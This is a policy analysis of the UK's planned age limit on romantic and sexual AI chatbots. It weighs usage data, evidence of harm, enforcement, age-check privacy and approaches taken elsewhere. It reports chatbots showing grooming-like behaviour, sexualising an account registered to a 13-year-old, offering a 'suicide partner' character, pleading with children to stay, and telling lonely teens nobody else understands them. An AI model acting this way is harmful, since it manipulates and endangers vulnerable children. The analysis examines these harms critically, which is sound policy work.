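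Ministers may use the power only to protect children from a risk of harm, but the harm need not involve illegal content. This makes it much better suited to relational harm than the power in section 216A. Ministers could, for example, require companion apps to switch off pleas for a child to stay. They have chosen to focus on sex, though the law does not require this.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 March to 26 May 2026 | Public consultation |
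| 15 June 2026 | Announcement of the age limits |
| July 2026 | Full response, which adds compulsory breaks |
| End of 2026 | Target for putting the social media regulations before Parliament |
| Spring 2027 | Social media ban due to take effect |
| Mid-2027 | Target for further regulations, presumably including those on chatbots |

The Act sets a deadline only for the first regulations under the new power, so ministers have no statutory deadline for the chatbot rules once they have put the social media rules before Parliament. Their own target has moved slightly, from within a year of the June statement to within a year of the July response.

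In December 2026 the age limit on romantic chatbots was still a plan. The consultation that opened on 8 December covers illegal content, not the age limit. Responsibility for online safety has passed to Lisa Nandy's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). In September she told MPs that the government would also require apps used by children to stop children from accessing or sharing nudity, according to Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026). That requirement could affect companion apps that send pictures.

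### Whether teenagers use romantic chatbots

The case for the limit depends first on whether minors use these products. For *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism interviewed four people who had built companion platforms. Dennis Colley, who launched HereHaven from Canada, said its core users were "16 to 25, give or take". Minh Luong, who built OpenCharacter, said most chats there were romantic or sexual roleplay and that users were "on the younger side", but the platform did not collect their ages.

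These interviews suggest that some users are minors, but they don't show how many. They covered ages 16 to 25, and eight of those ten ages are adult. The Bangor survey gives a better idea of the scale. It suggests that 4% of people aged 13 to 18 use a companion for romance or sex. The UK has roughly 800,000 people of each age, so that would be about 190,000 people.

The 190,000 figure includes some people who are already 18 and others who use ChatGPT for romance, so fewer minors than that may use dedicated romantic chatbots. But the figure may also miss some users, because teenagers may not want to tell a researcher that they have a chatbot girlfriend.

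### Whether simulated romance or sex harms them

DSIT cites research by the Internet Watch Foundation, Common Sense Media and the Center for Countering Digital Hate as evidence of behaviour resembling grooming on both romantic and general-purpose chatbots. DSIT also includes an account from Childline, a children's helpline, based on a 13-year-old girl. She had seen more explicit material online, but roleplaying sex with AI characters felt "more real". The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found characters built around incest, coercion and self-harm, including one that wanted a "perfect suicide partner".

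This is good evidence that some products are unsuitable for children. It is less useful for estimating how often these products cause lasting harm, and the companionship trials described earlier recruited adults.

The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) notes that scientific evidence about minors is limited. In the documented cases of emotional and relational harm, people of all ages had generally used chatbots for mental health support or for intimate or romantic interaction. An age limit on romantic chatbots would address only the intimate or romantic use.

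Parliament does not need to wait for a trial on children before it restricts their access to sexual chatbots, since the law already keeps pornography from them without such evidence. The argument is much weaker for romance without sex, because teenagers already read love stories and there is little evidence that an affectionate chatbot partner does more harm than a chatbot sold as a friend.

### Whether the rules can separate these products from others

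The AI Accountability Lab's *Policy Brief on AI Companions* argues that companion apps differ from ChatGPT because they are marketed as companions, which gives them more influence over their users. Regulators could judge a product's primary purpose by its marketing, its design or its use, and might reach a different answer with each.

OpenCharacter, for example, was designed as a general roleplay platform where people could create many kinds of character, but if Luong was right about the chats, its main use was romantic or sexual. *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026), a note by the law firm CMS, similarly reports criticism that the ban may miss general companion apps on which users create intimate characters.

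The table applies the June wording to four hard cases. The answers are inferences, since the regulations do not yet exist.

| Case | Would the ban on services apply? | Would the limit on features apply? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plays an affectionate boyfriend, without sex | No | Only if "intimate functionalities" include affection |
| ChatGPT plays a sexually explicit boyfriend | No | Yes, unless the rule covers only features "specifically designed" for this |
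| An AI character in a fantasy game falls in love with the player | Probably not | Only if the story becomes explicit, or if affection counts |
| A friendship bot starts telling the user that it loves them | Probably not | Only if affection counts |

A 15-year-old can ask ChatGPT to play a boyfriend called Sam who texts good morning, even if no setting or product page mentions relationships. OpenAI could train the model to refuse such requests, but it would then have to decide whether the model should also refuse a pupil who wants to practise asking someone to a dance.

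The game is a difficult case because the press release's phrase "sexual relationships or roleplay" could cover any roleplay, including a knight courting a princess or a chatbot acting as a French waiter. The government almost certainly meant sexual roleplay, since the progress statement refers to "sexual role-playing content". Under that wording, a studio could keep the love story and remove only the explicit scenes for players who had not proved their age.

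A friendship bot may become romantic without anyone at the firm deciding it should. Suppose a bot called Maya is instructed to act as a friend who loves hill walking. A lonely 16-year-old writes to her more and more tenderly, the model matches his tone, and after six months Maya says she loves him. The firm's advertisements and instructions haven't changed, so a test of primary purpose would give the same result as on the first day. A limit on features would work better because it could apply to the reply itself, but if it covered only sex, Maya could still tell him she loves him.

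### Whether age checks would keep minors out

Companion apps often have very weak age checks, so stronger ones could help. Biometric Update's *Companion chatbots not doing enough to protect kids* quotes Australia's eSafety commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, as saying that none of the four companion chatbots her office examined had meaningful checks. The chatbots relied mainly on users declaring their own age.

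DSIT cites an Internet Matters survey in which 32% of children said they had got around age checks. The most common method was giving a false birth date, which 13% of 9- to 16-year-olds had done, while 9% had borrowed someone else's account. A false birth date would not get a child past a photo ID check, so probably fewer than 32% could get past a strong check, though a borrowed account might still work.

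A larger problem is that children can switch to other platforms. After Character.AI stopped minors from chatting freely with its characters in 2025, many teenagers asked for alternatives on Reddit, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Small developers advertised to them. Luong gained his first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers. Noé Campo built another platform, Seewa AI, in three weeks.

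Whether a ban reduces harm depends partly on how many teenagers move to other sites and how much riskier those sites are. Suppose 100 teenagers lose access to a romantic chatbot, and 60 give up while 40 move to another site. The total risk falls by a fifth if the new site is twice as risky, but rises by a fifth if it is three times as risky.

These numbers are invented, but they show why enforcement against small sites matters. Ofcom already struggles to collect fines from providers abroad. Cutting off payments would do little to a site like Seewa, which was earning only about $100 a month when Campo spoke to the Bureau.

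### McStay's objection

McStay argues that even if age checks worked perfectly, the rule would not cover most of what teenagers do with AI companions, because they mostly turn to ChatGPT, which they use as a confidant rather than a romantic partner.

McStay thinks the main harm is confusion about whether a chatbot cares. A chatbot can tell a lonely teenager that "no one else will understand" without being erotic, so a rule about sexual roleplay would not prevent it. The Bangor survey found that 7% of users were withdrawing into relationships with chatbots, while 5% mentioned romance or sex.

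The government's consultation gives his argument some support. DSIT reports that 80% of people who answered the full questionnaire saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship, as did 68% of the 16- to 21-year-olds in the children's consultation. But DSIT's *Summary of evidence document* (2026) warns that respondents chose to take part and do not represent the public.

McStay's figures also give a reason not to treat every AI confidant as a danger, since two thirds of the teenage users said AI had no effect on their friendships. He wants regulators to treat emulated empathy, the appearance of caring, as the risk and to set rules for it in any chatbot. He does not call for an age limit on ChatGPT.

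The best reply to McStay is that a narrow rule can deal with the worst products first. Most teenagers may use ChatGPT, but the few who use sexual chatbots could face a much greater risk. Axios' *Mixed messages on AI for teens* (2025) reports that, in Common Sense Media's tests, general-purpose chatbots tended to have stricter safeguards than companion apps. The narrow rule also leaves pupils free to use ChatGPT for homework. McStay accepts that a ban on sexual roleplay is relatively easy to write.

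Those tests are more than 18 months old, and even then the difference was not complete. At the time, OpenAI was fixing a fault that had let ChatGPT produce sexual content for an account registered to a fictional 13-year-old. The reply also depends on the government taking a second step. Compulsory breaks would apply to ordinary conversations, but they would not stop a chatbot from telling a user that nobody else understands them.

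The age limit is easy to defend as a rule about sexual content, but it would do little for children who use chatbots for company, most of whom are probably not looking for sex. In *The UK plans to ban romantic AI chatbots for under-18s*, Reinecke, Lyreskog and colleagues welcomed the government's recognition that young people face distinct risks online, though their subtitle says young people "have bigger worries about AI".

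### What age checks cost adults

To keep children out of a service, a company has to find out which users are adults. On a romantic chatbot, an adult might have to provide a face scan or photo ID before a conversation about sex. If the company stored the ID with the conversation, a data breach could reveal both.

The risk is greater because some companion firms handle private messages badly. Seewa AI told users that their conversations were encrypted and stayed between them and their companion, but Campo admitted to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that he could read all of them. About a third of the photos users had uploaded were labelled "intimate".

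A separate company could reduce this risk by checking a customer's age and telling the chatbot firm only that the customer is over 18. It would not need to share the customer's name or see the conversations, but the customer would have to trust both companies to keep to this arrangement. DSIT wants to make reusable checks of this kind easier to get.

Some of the easier ways of checking age planned for social media would work less well for chatbots. DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026) says many adults will not need a new check because their account is more than 16 years old, has a credit card attached or uses an email address that has passed an age check. ChatGPT launched in 2022, so no ChatGPT account will be old enough to prove that its owner is 18 until 2040. Credit cards would help with some paying customers, but not with adults who use a free service or pay by debit card.

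Compulsory breaks for children could burden many more adults. The government says it will not put an age gate on general-purpose chatbots, but companies can't limit breaks to children without knowing or guessing which users are children. A company could estimate age from conversations, which would mean analysing adults' messages too. Or it could impose breaks on everyone who hasn't proved they are an adult, which would protect privacy but irritate adults by interrupting their work.

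In the consultation, 81% of parents and 63% of respondents to the full questionnaire agreed that adults should complete age checks more often if this makes children safer. The question covered only checks that work and did not mention sexual conversations, so the answers are weak evidence that adults would accept age checks for those conversations.

### What isolated teenagers could lose

A ban would also take away a source of comfort for some teenagers. A gay 16-year-old who is not ready to come out might practise talking about a boyfriend with an AI character before he tells anyone he knows. Some of his friends may be unkind about it, and his parents may react worse. Ambrose argues more generally that bans and age verification on social media cut children off from its benefits without targeting the risks.

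Much of this objection doesn't apply to the narrow limit, which leaves general-purpose chatbots available. The 16-year-old could still ask ChatGPT how to tell his parents. But he would lose a particular character, and people can grieve for a companion they know is artificial. Companies could make the change easier by giving notice and suggesting other sources of support.

A badly written rule could also stop children from asking chatbots for help with sexual abuse. DSIT's progress statement says children should not have "sexual discussions or relationships with chatbots". Taken literally, "sexual discussions" would include a girl asking whether what an adult did to her was abuse. Thorn's *As AI becomes part of kids’ response to online harm* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,000 American children aged 9 to 17. Those who had experienced an online sexual interaction were twice as likely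 to seek help from a chatbot as those who had been bullied online.

The regulations therefore need to distinguish sexual roleplay from questions about health, consent and abuse. A filter that blocks every message containing a sexual word would also block questions from the children who most need an answer.

### Other approaches

Character.AI set its own limit without waiting for the UK. In October 2025 it said that under-18s would no longer be able to "engage in open-ended chat with AI on our platform", according to NCOSE's *OpenAI, xAI, and MetaAI Must Restrict Minors from AI Chatbots* (2025), a statement by an American campaign group. IBTimes UK's *Teen Boys Ditch Real Girlfriends for AI Chatbots* gives 25 November 2025 as the date the limit took effect. The limit covers friendship as well as romance, so Character.AI does not have to decide when one becomes the other, but it also stops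 teenagers from having open-ended chats with fantasy characters.

California instead regulates how companion chatbots behave. Its law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and does not ban minors from using them. Companies must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. This is closer to what McStay wants, but a child who talks to a chatbot for an hour each night would never see the three-hour reminder.

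Australia's codes on age-restricted material cover several kinds of online service, including chatbots. eSafety says the codes protect children from a range of age-inappropriate content. The codes had only recently taken effect when eSafety published its findings on the four companion chatbots, so the weak checks it found do not show that the codes have failed.

| Approach | What it restricts for minors | State |
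|---|---|---|
| UK plan | Sexual chatbots and explicit features | Awaiting regulations |
| Character.AI | All open-ended chat with its characters | In effect since November 2025 |
| California | No general ban; rules on reminders and safety | In force since January 2026 |
| Australia | Age-inappropriate content | Codes in force |

CMS suggests the UK could look at design, and points to the Department for Education's standards for AI products in schools. These tell developers to avoid phrases such as "You can trust me" and "You shouldn't mention this to anyone else", and suggest messages that send a pupil back to a classmate or teacher. The standards are for educational products, but a companion app could follow the same advice, and a regulator could test whether it did.

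DSIT says the Wellcome Trust will fund independent studies, involving tens of thousands of teenagers, of how the social media ban affects mental health. The researchers could also ask participants how often they use chatbots for company. If some 14-year-olds replace Snapchat with ChatGPT, a ban intended to give them more time with friends could increase the chatbot use that worries McStay.
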